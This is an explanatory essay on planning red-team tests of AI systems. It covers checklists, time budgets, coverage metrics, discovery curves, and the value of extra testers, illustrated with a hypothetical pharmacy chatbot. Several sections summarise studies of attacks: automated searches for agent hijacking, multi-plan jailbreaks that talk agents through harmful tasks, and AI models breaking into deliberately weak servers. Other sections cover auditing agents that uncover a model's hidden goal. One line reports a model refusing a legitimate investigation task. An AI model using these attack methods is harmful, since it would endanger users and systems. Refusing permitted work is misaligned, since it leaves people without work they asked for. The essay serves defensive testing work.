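Testers still need expectations to decide where to look. With three days to search, they should spend more time on how the chatbot handles prescriptions than on its answers about opening hours. Expectations can also be correct, as they were for the students who knew that every display had a target.

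Neglecting rare targets can be a reasonable use of attention. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed data from a baggage-screening game with 78 kinds of illegal item. Players spotted 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Mitroff thinks players had adjusted to how often each item came up. That makes sense when the goal is a high score, but an airport screener who did the same might miss a rare and dangerous item such as a bomb.

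The same thing can happen in red-teaming. Suppose the pharmacy chatbot's conversations cover ten subjects, and it has four flaws in handling prescriptions, four in handling accounts, and the dosing fault. The testers correctly suspect that there are flaws in prescriptions and accounts, and they have time for 200 conversations. Each conversation about a subject has a 2% chance of exposing any given flaw in it, so n conversations about that subject find the flaw with probability 1 − 0.98ⁿ.

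| Conversations on each of the two suspected subjects | Conversations on each of the other eight | Flaws found on average, out of nine | Chance of finding the dosing fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 3.0 | 33% |
| 60 | 10 | 5.8 | 18% |
| 80 | 5 | 6.5 | 10% |
| 92 | 2 | 6.8 | 4% |

The testers' good guess more than doubles the number of flaws they find, but it also makes them miss the dosing fault 96 times in 100. That rises to 98 if they are so focused on privacy that they recognise bad dosing advice only half the time. If they had guessed wrong and put 92 conversations into each of two subjects with no flaws, they would have found 0.4 flaws on average.

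Testers find the most flaws on average with the most lopsided plan in the table. But reducing the 92 conversations to 80 loses only about a third of an ordinary flaw on average, and raises the chance of finding the dosing fault from 4% to 10%. That is worthwhile if the dosing fault matters more than about six ordinary flaws, which it probably does if it could poison a child.

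## Which working rules help a tester miss less?

A plan to spend some time on unlikely subjects is hard to stick to once something interesting turns up. It may help testers to list the risks before they start, give each risk a share of the time, log a find and move on, search again after a find, consider rival explanations, stop at set times to take stock, and practise on planted targets. Almost all the evidence on these rules comes from radiology, laboratory searches and software inspection. Much of it is disappointing, though the rule that takes the least effort, naming the risk, did very well in one trial.

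### Naming the risks

Microsoft's red team, which had tested more than 100 AI products by October 2024, starts from the harm a product could do and works backwards to the ways it could happen. The team asks what the system can do and where people will use it (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025, *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*). The same model is much riskier when it summarises patients' records than when it helps someone write a story. The team also considers both attackers and ordinary users who stumble on a failure.

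For the pharmacy chatbot, this method leads quickly to the dosing fault, because giving a child too much medicine is an obvious harm. A team that starts from a list of attacks could easily miss the fault, since the parent isn't attacking anything.

Naming a risk counters testers' habit of looking only for what they already expect. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) asked 150 people, most of them software engineers, to review 160 lines of code with two planted security flaws. The first was that the code wrote customers' unencrypted passwords to a log file. The second was that it protected stored passwords with an outdated method. Of the 33 people who got no special instructions, one found the first flaw and seven found the second. Of the 41 told to look for security problems, 19 found the first and 25 found the second.

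That is a large gain from a sentence or two of instructions. But the code had no other planted faults, so the experiment can't show whether people who focused on security missed more bugs of other kinds.

### What a detailed checklist adds

Two other groups in the same experiment got both the security instruction and a checklist. One checklist had 22 items, and the other had seven, all relevant to the code, including items that pointed to the two flaws. Neither group did reliably better than the group that got only the instruction.

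Checklists did help in some medical trials. Kok, Abed and Robben (2017), in *Does the Use of a Checklist Help Medical Students*, had 40 students read 18 chest X-rays. Half of the students had a list of anatomical areas, pitfalls and commonly missed diagnoses. *Development and validation of a checklist* reports on medical physicists who looked for errors in radiotherapy plans. Nartker, Alaoui-Soce and Wolfe (2020), in *Visual search errors are persistent in a laboratory analog*, returned to the laboratory search in which people look for specific objects and broad categories, such as furniture. Their checklist version required a yes or no answer for every target on every display.

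| Searchers and targets | Found without a checklist | Found with a checklist | Reliable difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students, X-rays with several abnormalities | 41.9% | 50.1% | Yes |
| Medical students, X-rays with one abnormality | 25.0% | 27.5% | No |
| Physicists, errors in radiotherapy plans | 68% | 88% | Yes |
| Trainee physicists, errors in radiotherapy plans | 53% | 70% | No |
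| Untrained searchers, objects from broad categories | About 70% | About 82% | Yes |
| Developers looking for security flaws, logged passwords | 46% | 46% with either list | No |
| Developers looking for security flaws, outdated method | 61% | 57% (long list), 68% (short list) | No |

Some of these gains may be smaller than they look. The eight physicists all worked without the checklist first, so practice could explain part of their improvement. In the laboratory search, objects from the broad categories appeared in 18% of displays in the checklist experiment, compared with 10% in the earlier one, so the prevalence effect may explain part of that gain. The checklist also slowed people down. They took about 8.5 seconds per display, compared with roughly three when they answered only two questions.

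Checklists can make experts perform worse. A team led by Berbaum found that radiologists did less well with one, and suggested that it disrupted their usual way of searching. Some students in the X-ray trial worried that an incomplete list could mislead the person reading the X-ray. For example, someone who sees "rib fractures" on the list may forget that ribs can have other diseases.

Results from software inspection are also mixed. Braz and colleagues cite one student experiment in which people with a checklist found more problems than people who read freely, and raised half as many false alarms. Three other experiments found no reliable difference. Perspective-based reading gives each reviewer a role instead of a list. One might read as the future user and another as the person who will test the program. Experiments on this method have had mixed results too. The instruction to look for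 security problems was similar because it gave people a viewpoint and left the details to them.

### Looking everywhere in order

Radiology textbooks recommend inspecting the parts of an image in a fixed order so that none is skipped. Kok, Jarodzka and colleagues (2015), in *Systematic viewing in radiology*, tested this advice by training 75 medical students to view images in a fixed order, to cover the whole image in any order, or to look at whatever caught their attention. Students taught a fixed order did no better than those who followed their attention, and those taught to cover the whole image in any order did worst. How much of the image students looked at was not reliably related to how well they did.

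In the same paper, radiologists looked at about 50% of a normal X-ray and students looked at about 63%, although the radiologists were, if anything, more accurate. The 2019 review *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology* also found the evidence for systematic viewing inadequate.

This probably understates how much a systematic search can help a red-teamer, because a chatbot's flaw, unlike an abnormality on an X-ray, isn't visible until somebody has the right conversation. A tester who never mixes Spanish with English can't notice the dosing fault, however alert she is. A red-teamer's list should therefore include the situations to create as well as the failures to look for.

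### Time allowances and checkpoints

A time allowance sets in advance how many hours a tester spends on each risk. It keeps her from neglecting the less interesting risks when she has found something exciting elsewhere, and it discourages her from giving up on a risk after a few harmless answers. However, she may have to leave a promising line of testing just before it reveals a flaw, or spend an afternoon on a risk where there are no flaws to find.

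Checkpoints can reduce this problem. At set times, the tester stops, compares her log with the list and moves hours between risks if she has a good reason. She can ask which situations she hasn't tried, whether her last 20 conversations were all variations on one idea, and whether she noticed anything odd but didn't write it down. The last question might have helped the testers of the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

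Both rules are supported more by reasoning than by trials. Making testers continue isn't enough by itself, since AuditBench's agents had to use up a fixed budget and still missed most flaws when they had only chat. A checkpoint should therefore change what the tester tries next. It takes perhaps 20 minutes and interrupts her work. Statistical stopping rules are a more formal way to decide when to stop.

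### Moving on after a find

When a tester finds a possible flaw, she can save the conversation and settings, repeat the conversation once or twice to check that it wasn't a fluke, and return to the search, leaving the investigation for later. This leaves her more time to search. It may also free her attention and make her less likely to keep looking for the same kind of flaw.

Some indirect evidence supports this. According to the review by Adamo and colleagues, students searching for Ts missed fewer second targets when researchers showed them the same display again later without the first target. A red-teamer can't remove a flaw from the chatbot, but she can clear it from her screen before she continues testing. One exception is a flaw that could hurt someone today in a chatbot already in use, which she should report at once.

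Searching again after finding a flaw addresses the same errors more directly. *Why we still miss breast cancers* advises radiologists to survey the whole image before they focus on an obvious abnormality, and to deliberately search again afterwards. This is expert advice that the article doesn't test.

Requiring a second search may achieve little. In another experiment, Nartker and colleagues asked people first whether a display had any of the specific targets, and then whether it had anything from the broad categories. People still missed 35% of the category objects. They took a little over two seconds to answer the first question but only about one to answer the next, so most of them weren't really searching again. They did seem to search harder the second time if they had already found something, but no display had two targets, so the experiment couldn't show whether searching harder would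 have helped them find another.

A second pass therefore needs time set aside for it and a different question. For example, the tester could reread her transcripts looking for anything except privacy failures. Doing this after every find would take too long in a short test, so it makes more sense to do it once, after the first serious find or near the end.

### Listing rival explanations

A tester who notices something odd can still misread it, as AuditBench's agents did when they mistook growing enthusiasm for sycophancy. One remedy is to write down several possible explanations before choosing one.

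In *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially*, Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues (2021) had 90 medical students diagnose six simulated patients with breathing trouble. A control group gave only a final diagnosis. A second group also wrote down and ranked every diagnosis they considered. A third group did the same with a printed list of 17 possible causes that included the correct diagnosis for only half of the patients.

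| | Correct final diagnoses | Average time per patient | Average confidence (10–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final diagnosis only | 49% | 2 min 59 s | 59 |
| Wrote down their own alternatives | 53% | 3 min 28 s | 65 |
| Printed list with the right answer | 75% | 3 min 52 s | 73 |
| Printed list without the right answer | 43% | 4 min 20 s | 68 |

Only the list with the right diagnosis reliably improved accuracy. Students who wrote down their own alternatives included the right diagnosis 69% of the time but settled on it only 53% of the time, so failing to think of it explains only some of their errors. Both printed lists made students more confident, even the one without the right diagnosis. None of the instructions led students to order more or better diagnostic tests.

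So just telling a red-teamer to consider alternatives probably won't help her much. A list of flaws that other teams have found in similar systems could help her find flaws of a known type, but with a new type it might only make her surer of a wrong answer. The students' choice of tests didn't change, which suggests also requiring testers to run a conversation that would come out differently under each explanation, though nobody in this experiment tried that.

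### Practice targets

If rare targets make people less alert, an organiser could slip known failures into the transcripts testers read, but the obvious ways of doing this haven't worked well. Nartker and colleagues showed people a clearly marked object every ten displays, usually one from a target category, and it didn't reduce misses. Even with one category to remember, people missed 26% of its members. They easily recognised the marked objects, so they hadn't forgotten what to look for.

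*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases didn't improve detection compared with having two people screen the images. Adding easy or common targets may even do harm. *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* found that people still missed the rarer targets more often when researchers added many common ones. If an organiser keeps planting privacy leaks, testers may get better at spotting leaks but not dosing errors.

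Feedback can help or hurt, depending on the mix of cases. *When experience does not promote expertise* concludes from tests of security professionals that feedback does not solve the problem of missing rare fake IDs. But *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of skin lesions, found that full feedback on one batch affected judgments in the next. People were less willing to call a lesion cancer after a batch with few cancers, and more willing after a batch with many.

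Caruso and colleagues describe a mammogram experiment in which exaggerated feedback about misses made people too ready to report cancers.

The most promising version is therefore a short warm-up. The tester reads a batch of transcripts containing many different known failures, learns which ones she missed, and then starts on the real transcripts. She will probably raise more false alarms afterwards, and someone has to check them.

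### Making an automated search vary

Automated red-teamers can narrow to one style of attack, as Tava's did. Programmers can prevent this by building variety into the search. For example, AuditBench's helper models wrote many different prompts at a time.

A more elaborate approach keeps an archive of attacks. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) describes a program that repeatedly picks some attacks from the archive, alters or combines them, tries the results, and updates the archive. In MAP-Elites, the archive is a grid in which each cell stands for a combination, such as a type of harm and a style of conversation. A new attack competes only with the attack already in its cell, so a mediocre attack of a new kind can stay in the archive even when attacks of familiar kinds are stronger. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that novelty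 search goes further and rewards attacks for being unlike earlier ones, either in addition to their success or instead of it.

Go-Explore, a method first shown to work on games, archives situations instead of attacks. The program picks a situation it has rarely visited, restores it exactly, tries variations from there, and saves anything new. *Large Empirical Case Study* (Bhatt, Wood and colleagues, 2026) used it to look for ways to hijack an agent built on GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old OpenAI model. The agent could handle files and email, browse the web and run commands.

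The program has to decide what counts as new. When it compared only the tools that the agent used, it treated all refusals as the same, and 96% of the things an attacker might want ended up in a single cell. The team then tried a more detailed label that included recent messages, tool inputs and outputs. In five runs that differed only in their random starting point, the simple label led to 2, 0, 1, 3 and 3 security alerts, and the detailed label to 16, 0, 1, 4 and 2. Without the first run of each, both labels average 1.75. The detailed label may have been no better, but a tester who did only the first run would have seen it produce eight times as many alerts. Bhatt and colleagues found that their averages seemed to settle after three or four runs.

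They also gave the program large bonuses for alerts that looked like real attacks. Alerts fell from 16 to one, and the agent's tool calls fell from 84 to seven. But they tested this only from the starting point that had, by luck, produced 16 alerts, so the bonuses may have done less damage than it seems. In a separate test with the simple label, the bonuses led to 18 alerts, none of them a real attack. Because these bonuses rewarded apparent success, the result is only weak evidence against rewarding novelty.

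Bhatt and colleagues also ran up to 100 copies of the program with different starting points. The number of confirmed attacks kept growing, reaching 54 with 100 copies, but the number of attack types stopped at four after about 20 copies. A report that gave only the number of attacks would have made the last 80 copies look much more useful than they were.

### Six measures, and a score that is too easy to fill

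Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, report six measures for an automated search:

- **Discovery rate:** distinct confirmed flaws per unit of time.
- **Coverage:** how many of six risk categories have at least one flaw.
- **Severity:** how serious the flaws are.
- **False positives:** the share of reported flaws that experts reject when they check a sample.
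- **Reproducibility:** how often a flaw appears again when someone repeats the test.
- **Novelty:** how different the attacks are from the starting examples and from published tests.

One red-teaming search required both varied prompts and coverage of six flaw categories. On OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B, it found 47 flaws across all six. Without the coverage rule, it found 44 flaws in only two categories. Without the variety rule, it found 39 in four. In this trial, the two rules didn't reduce the number of flaws found.

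The coverage measure has two weaknesses. A category counts as covered after one flaw, so one flaw in each of the six categories is enough for a perfect score. And because the measure counts only the flaws found, a category that testers searched hard without success scores the same as one they never tried. The human experts whom Wei and colleagues used for comparison scored five out of six because they found nothing in one category, and the score doesn't show whether they tried it.

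Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, avoid the second problem by reporting separately where a search has tried something, where it has found a flaw, and where someone has confirmed a repair. (Process reward models are AI models that score each step of another model's reasoning.) Reporting how these figures change during the search also helps. *Manifold of Failure* (2026) plots coverage, variety and average severity over 15,000 steps, which shows whether a search was still reaching new areas near the end.

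But any of these figures can make testing look complete if the categories are too broad. For example, the pharmacy testers might list six subjects and hold ten conversations on each, nearly all of them short, in English and with a patient. Their coverage by subject would be 100%. Dividing each subject by language (English, Spanish or mixed), length (short or long) and who is asking (a patient, a parent or a carer) gives 18 situations per subject, or 108 in all. If the 60 conversations fell into 12 of these, coverage would be 11%. The situation with the dosing fault, a long conversation about medicines with a parent who mixes languages, would probably be among the 96 they didn't test.

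Finer categories take more conversations to test, however. Ten tries in a situation give testers a good chance of seeing a flaw that appears one time in five, but ten tries in each of the 108 situations would take 1,080 conversations. Even then, testers might miss the fault, because none of the 108 descriptions includes an earlier dose. It makes sense to divide the most dangerous subjects finely and leave the others broad.

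High coverage limits how many flaws can remain, but the worst one may still be among them. Shihab and Afrin simulated a search over a grid of 576 cells, each with a known severity between 0 and 1, and assumed that every cell the search reached was repaired. When coverage rose from 55% to 82%, the worst remaining severity stayed at 0.95. At 96% coverage, it was still 0.62.

To limit the worst case, testers need to know that similar inputs lead to similar harm. Shihab and Afrin prove that in that case

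worst remaining harm ≤ ε + L × r

where ε is the most harm found at any tested input after the repairs, r is the greatest distance from any possible input to the nearest tested one, and L is the most that harm can increase per unit of distance. For a chatbot, L could be so large that the formula promises almost nothing. In the pharmacy example, one added sentence about an earlier dose is enough to turn a safe conversation into a dangerous one.

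### A 40-hour plan

Suppose the pharmacy chain turns its chatbot into a full customer-service agent that can also issue refunds and change delivery addresses. One tester has 40 hours before launch, with access and test accounts already working. The split of hours below is based on a judgement about where harm is likely and serious. No experiment shows that it is the best split.

| Work | Hours |
|---|---|
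| Write the list of harms and situations before opening the chatbot | 2 |
| Wrong or dangerous advice about medicines | 8 |
| Access to other customers' records | 5 |
| Refunds, orders and address changes that it shouldn't make | 4 |
| Obeying instructions hidden in messages or documents it reads | 3 |
| Poor responses to emergencies and people in distress | 3 |
| Reserve for risks not on the list | 5 |
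| Three checkpoints of 20 minutes each | 1 |
| Investigating logged finds | 4 |
| Second pass through the transcripts | 3 |
| Report | 2 |

She writes her own list of risks before reading the chain's, then adds anything she missed. Under medicines, she notes situations as well as subjects: long conversations, mixed languages, someone asking on behalf of a child, and someone who has already taken a dose. She then spends one hour on each of the five risks before examining any of them in more depth. This gives her an early view of the whole system, as radiologists are advised to get.

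In hour three, the first hour of testing, the chatbot reveals another customer's prescriptions. She saves the conversation, repeats it twice, and notes the settings and her first guess at the cause. Because the flaw is serious, she phones the chain straight away. If the old version of the chatbot may have the same flaw, the chain needs to check it today. This takes about half an hour, and she spends the rest of the hour looking for other ways the chatbot might expose records. In hour four she moves on to medicines as planned.

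At the first checkpoint, around hour ten, she decides how much of the four-hour investigation budget to use on the leak. If she wants more than four hours, she takes the extra time from the remaining records hours, not from medicines. She keeps the reserve for risks that nobody listed. She can use it to investigate anything odd she has noticed, or to try the chatbot as different customers would, without looking for a particular failure.

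She starts the second pass with a short warm-up on transcripts with known failures of several kinds. She then rereads her own transcripts, beginning with those from just after the leak, when she was most likely to be distracted. Her 28 hours of searching, at five conversations an hour, produce about 140 transcripts, so she has little more than a minute for each.

The plan helps mainly by protecting the hours set aside for medicines. In eight hours, she can hold 40 conversations about medicines. If each has a 2% chance of exposing the dosing fault, as in the earlier example, she has a 55% chance of finding it. If she spent half of those hours on the leak instead, her chance would fall to 33%.

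If the chain postpones the launch to fix the leak, she should still finish the plan, because that repair won't fix the dosing fault. She will also need extra hours to test the repaired version.

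## Is it better to search longer or to add independent testers?

Suppose the pharmacy chain can pay for another 40 hours of testing. It can give them to the tester who has just finished her 40-hour plan, or hire a second tester for the same week. If the second tester would search exactly as the first does, the chain will find the same number of flaws on average either way. Hiring her is better if she would look in different places or notice different things, but worse if she needs days to learn the system or if finding a flaw requires one person to work on it for a long time.

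### The discovery curve

Let r be the number of times per hour that a tester would run into a given flaw on average, and suppose r stays the same throughout the test. Divide t hours into n short intervals. Her chance of missing the flaw in any one interval is about 1 − rt/n, so her chance of missing it in all of them is (1 − rt/n)ⁿ. As the intervals get shorter, this approaches e^(−rt), so

chance of finding the flaw within t hours = 1 − e^(−rt)

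| How often she would meet the flaw | Found within 40 hours | Found within 80 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Once an hour (r = 1) | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| Once in 10 hours (r = 0.1) | 98% | Nearly 100% |
| Once in 100 hours (r = 0.01) | 33% | 55% |

Adding up these chances for every flaw in a system gives the average number of flaws found, and plotting that number against testing effort gives a discovery curve. For a system with one flaw of each kind in the table, the curve reaches 1.7 flaws after 10 hours, 2.3 after 40 and 2.55 after 80. It flattens once the tester has found the easy flaws, but the rare flaw still has about an even chance of being undetected after 80 hours.

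In practice, the rate at which a tester finds flaws changes during a test. She may find hard flaws faster in her second week if she learns how the system works, but she will find them more slowly if she keeps using the same methods.

### What a second tester adds

If two testers each find a flaw at rate r and search independently for t hours each, the chance that both miss it is e^(−rt) × e^(−rt) = e^(−2rt). One tester who searches for 2t hours has the same chance of missing it.

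But testers differ. Suppose half the testers the chain could hire would think of bilingual parents with sick children and find the dosing fault on average once in 10 hours, while the other half would find it once in 1,000 hours. The chain can't tell which kind it is hiring. One tester working 80 hours finds the fault 54% of the time, because the extra hours hardly help if she is the slower kind. Two testers working 40 hours each find it 76% of the time.

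In this model, the gain from splitting the hours equals the variance, across the testers the chain might hire, in each tester's chance of missing the flaw in 40 hours. The gain is therefore never negative, and it is zero when all testers are alike.

Start-up time reduces the gain from adding a tester. If each tester spends her first 10 hours learning the system, one tester has 70 hours to search and two have 30 each. Two testers are still much more likely to find the dosing fault, at 74% compared with 53% for one. But if every tester would find a flaw once in 100 hours on average, one tester finds it 50% of the time and two find it 45% of the time. Two testers can also work in the same week, which helps when the launch date is fixed.

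### Five evaluators and 84%

Usability testing, which looks for features that confuse a product's users, has a well-known formula for the value of extra people. Jakob Nielsen and Thomas Landauer published it in 1993:

share of problems found = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Here k is the number of evaluators and p is the chance that one evaluator finds a given problem. The formula is the discovery curve with the number of evaluators in place of hours. Nielsen and Landauer's average p was 0.31, so five evaluators should find 1 − 0.69⁵, or about 84%, of the problems. This calculation became the basis for the popular advice that five evaluators are enough.

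The formula is correct if every flaw is equally easy to find. If some flaws are harder to find than others, using the average chance of finding a flaw gives too high an answer. Suppose an evaluator has a 60% chance of finding each of half the flaws and a 2% chance of finding each of the others. The average is still 31%.

| Evaluators | Found if every flaw has a 31% chance | Found if half have 60% and half have 2% |
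|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 31% |
| 5 | 84% | 54% |
| 10 | 98% | 59% |
| 60 | Nearly 100% | 85% |

The first few evaluators find nearly all the easy flaws, and after that each new person adds very little. The team can't see this directly, because it can only estimate p from the flaws it has found, which are mostly the easy ones. In this example, five evaluators would estimate p at about 57% and conclude that they had found more than 98% of the flaws.

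### The evaluator effect

People who examine the same product often report very different problems, which usability researchers call the evaluator effect. Jacobsen, Hertzum and John (1998), in *The evaluator effect in usability studies*, had four evaluators separately analyse recordings of the same four test sessions. Of the 93 problems they found in total, 20% were found by all four evaluators and 46% were each found by only one.

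These evaluators all watched the same recordings, so their findings differed because of what they recognised or chose to report, not because of which problems they had a chance to see.

The figures also suggest that some problems were much easier to spot than others. If each evaluator had had a 50% chance of spotting any given problem, about 7% of the problems on the combined list would have been found by all four evaluators and about 27% by only one. Both actual shares were higher.

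Evaluators also disagreed about which problems mattered. Each chose the ten most severe from the full list of 93, and no problem appeared on all four lists. Eleven problems appeared on more than one list, but four of those had originally been found by only one or two evaluators. Severe problems were still somewhat easier to find. *The Evaluator Effect in Usability Tests* (1998), by the same researchers, reports that 41% of them were found by all four evaluators and 22% by only one.

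Four people are a small sample, but *The evaluator effect*, a review of eleven studies, found the same pattern among novice and experienced evaluators, in simple and complex systems, and with three different methods. The usual measure of agreement between two evaluators is the number of problems both found divided by the number at least one found. It ranged from 5% to 65%, according to MeasuringU's *The Value of Multiple Evaluators in Heuristic Evaluations*.

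Low overlap between testers' findings is a good reason to add testers if the problems are real. Usability studies rarely have a list of planted problems to check against, so some problems that only one evaluator reported may have been false alarms. Someone also has to decide whether two differently worded reports describe the same problem, and a strict reader will find less overlap than a lenient one.

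### Anthropic's auditing agents

*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Anthropic, July 2025) describes three agents that provide the clearest case for using many AI investigators instead of one.

One agent was an investigator that could chat with a model, search its training data and use tools that read its internal activity. Anthropic gave it the same task it had earlier given human teams, which was to discover a goal that a model had been trained to keep secret. A single investigation succeeded 13% of the time under realistic conditions. The agents tended to fixate on early hypotheses, much as a tester might keep rewording attempts to get customers' records. Anthropic then ran many investigations in parallel and had an outer agent combine their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%.

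Many investigations take many times the effort of one, so this wasn't a comparison of equal budgets. Still, the reason for the failures suggests that the extra effort was better spent on fresh starts than on longer runs. An agent that settles on the wrong idea in its first hour will probably still be pursuing it in the tenth. The agents also sometimes lost track of what they had done during a long investigation, which people are less likely to do.

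If four independent investigations each had a 13% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 43% of the time. So if the outer agent had many more than four to work with, either the runs tended to fail together or combining them lost some correct answers. A simple vote might have lost even more, because a popular wrong answer can easily get more votes than the right one when only 13% of investigators have the right one.

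Another agent searched broadly, holding hundreds of probing conversations with a model in parallel without a hypothesis about what was wrong. It found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. Anthropic also used it on Claude Opus 4 before release, where it found behaviours that nobody had planted, including the model's drift into a state of "spiritual bliss". But it also produced many possibly worrying transcripts that a person had to read.

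The last agent built tests for a behaviour that a researcher described. In 88% of runs, its test distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. Most of its failures involved a few subtle or rare behaviours, so running it again would mostly have helped with behaviours it could already handle.

Anthropic used the hidden-goal task both to develop the investigator and to test it, so results on a new task might be worse.

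### Newer agents, and mixtures of them

More recent investigators still miss a great deal. Even the best agents in AuditBench succeeded in fewer than 60% of runs. They all used a small model, but stronger models miss things too. *How good are slop-vestigators?* gave twelve models an investigation with a limit of 10 minutes, 30 minutes or two hours, and ran each model three times at each limit. The score depended 70% on how many of the findings the model's report covered and 30% on its overall summary. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average score, 51.5%, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 48.6%.

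The Opus 5 runs aren't good evidence of whether more time helps, because Opus 5 sometimes refused the task and a weaker model, Opus 4.8, took over. This happened in two of the three 30-minute runs and all three two-hour runs.

Combining different models can help considerably. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) had five models audit a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks for AI) with 24 known faults. The best single model found 13 of them (54.2%). The five together found 20 (83.3%), and each found at least one that the others missed. The audit covered 50 tasks, took less than 12 minutes and cost under $15. It would be fairer to compare the five models with five runs of the best one, since repeated runs also differ from each other.

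AuditBench's results allow a rough version of that comparison. Agents with Petri's summaries did worse overall than agents with chat alone but were better at finding some behaviours, and Sheshadri and colleagues suggested that Petri could complement ordinary questioning. The table uses the success rates for two behaviours where the two kinds of agent differed widely, and assumes that runs succeed or fail independently.

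| | Finds deference to users who are wrong | Finds the concern for animal welfare |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with chat alone | 27% | 94% |
| One agent with Petri's summaries | 64% | 58% |
| Two agents with chat alone | 46% | 99.6% |
| One agent of each kind | 74% | 97% |

Replacing the second ordinary agent with one that is worse on average raises the chance of finding the deference by 28 points and lowers the chance of finding the concern for animal welfare by about two points. For most of the other 12 behaviours, the replacement might bring a smaller gain or a loss. Still, a team that picks testers only by their average scores could end up with several who find the same flaws.

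### Consistent and varied searchers

Running one model many times shows how much its searches differ. Erdem (2026), in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, ran four AI models 100 times each against a server with three deliberately weak services. Each run lasted up to 25 steps. The instructions listed the stages of an attack, and the software nudged the model to move on if it repeated itself or got stuck on one stage.

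| | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-Coder 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that broke into all three services | 85 | 56 | 25 |
| Different sequences of stages in 100 runs | 48 | 98 | 69 |
| Runs that stopped too soon of their own accord | 8 | 21 | 72 |
| Runs that reached the step limit with work left | 7 | 23 | 3 |

The table leaves out Claude Sonnet 4, which broke into all three services in 61 runs. An overload at Anthropic cut 39 of Claude's runs short, and its randomness setting was higher than the other models', so Erdem advises against comparing its variety with theirs.

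GPT-4o-mini almost never took the same route twice, but it finished the job less often than the more consistent Gemini. Its variety still had some value, since every GPT-4o-mini run broke into at least one service, while eight Gemini runs broke into none. But changing the order of stages doesn't necessarily lead to a different kind of flaw, and all three weaknesses were ordinary ones that the instructions pointed towards. Variety might help more on a system with unknown and unusual flaws.

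The models also had different strengths. Gemini broke into the web application in 92% of runs, the file server in 85%, and the third service, remote login, in 92%. GPT-4o-mini's rates were 69%, 98% and 83%. If runs are independent, two Gemini runs would together break into about 2.96 of the three services on average, and so would one run of each model. Mixing models would have gained nothing here because Gemini usually broke into each of the three.

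The bottom two rows of the table show when extra time could help. A higher step limit might have helped some of the 23 GPT-4o-mini runs that ran out of steps. It would not have helped the 72 Qwen runs that ended early, 52 of them because the model declared itself finished with services still untouched. A team that uses AI testers should therefore check why its runs ended before it makes them longer.

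Erdem's results also give a reason to run long, continuous searches. In 57% of Qwen's runs and 49% of GPT-4o-mini's, the model used something it had found in one service to try to get into another, without being told to. Gemini and Claude never did. Qwen could see its whole history, and GPT-4o-mini ran for the most steps, whereas Gemini and Claude had shorter runs and could see only the last five or so exchanges. The models differed in other ways, so memory may not be the cause. But a flaw that takes two discoveries to expose is easy to miss if different testers make them and don't share what they found.

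All of these models were small or old by the standards of 2026, so their success rates are weak evidence of how current models would perform. But the difference between running out of steps and giving up early should matter for any model.

### Time to the first success

In Erdem's study, the models that broke in did so for the first time between the fourth and sixth step on average. Measuring only the time to the first success would have made the three models in the table look about equally good, although their rates of full success ranged from 25% to 85%.

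Time to first success is more useful for comparing how well different systems resist the same attacker. Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful to a Fault*, used it to test AI agents on 44 harmful tasks, each worded in four ways. One model wrote a plan that split the task into steps, and another tried to talk the target agent through them. If a plan failed, the models tried another, stopping at the first success or after ten plans. Each plan was limited to ten turns of conversation.

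Let D(s) be the share of tasks for which at least one of the first s plans works. Plotted against s, it is a discovery curve that counts plans instead of hours. Talokar and colleagues summarise it by adding up its values:

score = D(1) + D(2) + … + D(10)

Suppose two agents each give in on 60% of tasks within ten plans. One gives in on the first plan or not at all, so its score is 10 × 0.6 = 6. The other gives in on another 6% of tasks with each plan, so its score is 0.06 + 0.12 + … + 0.60 = 3.3. The ordinary success rate is 60% for both, but an attacker with little time would do much better against the first.

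Talokar and colleagues also scored how much of each harmful task the agents completed, from 0 to 100. Allowing five plans instead of ten lowered the score by only 9.4% on average.

| Target agent | One direct request | Up to 5 plans | Up to 10 plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | 35.1 | 67.8 | 72.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31.2 | 57.2 | 61.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 45.9 | 47.6 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 24.3 | 29.7 | 34.1 |
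| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.0 | 28.0 | 32.3 |

For three of the five agents, switching from a direct request to five planned conversations raised the score far more than adding another five plans did. X-Teaming, an older method designed for chatbots, also had five plans but scored lower than the direct requests, with 2.2 against Claude and 27.0 against Qwen. Its scores may have been lower partly because a weaker model wrote its plans.

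A measure that stops at the first success can't show how many other flaws the system has. If the pharmacy chatbot reveals a stranger's prescriptions on the first morning, the time to first success is a few hours, whether or not the dosing fault exists. The measure also gives a trivial failure the same weight as a dangerous one unless someone defines success carefully, and it covers only the goals on the list. When ten plans fail, Talokar and colleagues correctly treat the result as "no success yet", because an eleventh plan or a different attacker might succeed.

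### When testers share a blind spot

The formulas so far assume that testers miss flaws independently. If they don't, a second tester adds less. Let m be the average chance that a tester misses the dosing fault in her 40 hours, v the variance of that chance between testers, and ρ the correlation between the two testers' chances. Then

chance that both miss it = m² + ρv

In the pharmacy example, m is about 0.49 and v about 0.22. Two unrelated testers (ρ = 0) find the fault 76% of the time. This falls to 65% when ρ = 0.5 and to 54% when ρ = 1, the same rate as one tester with 80 hours.

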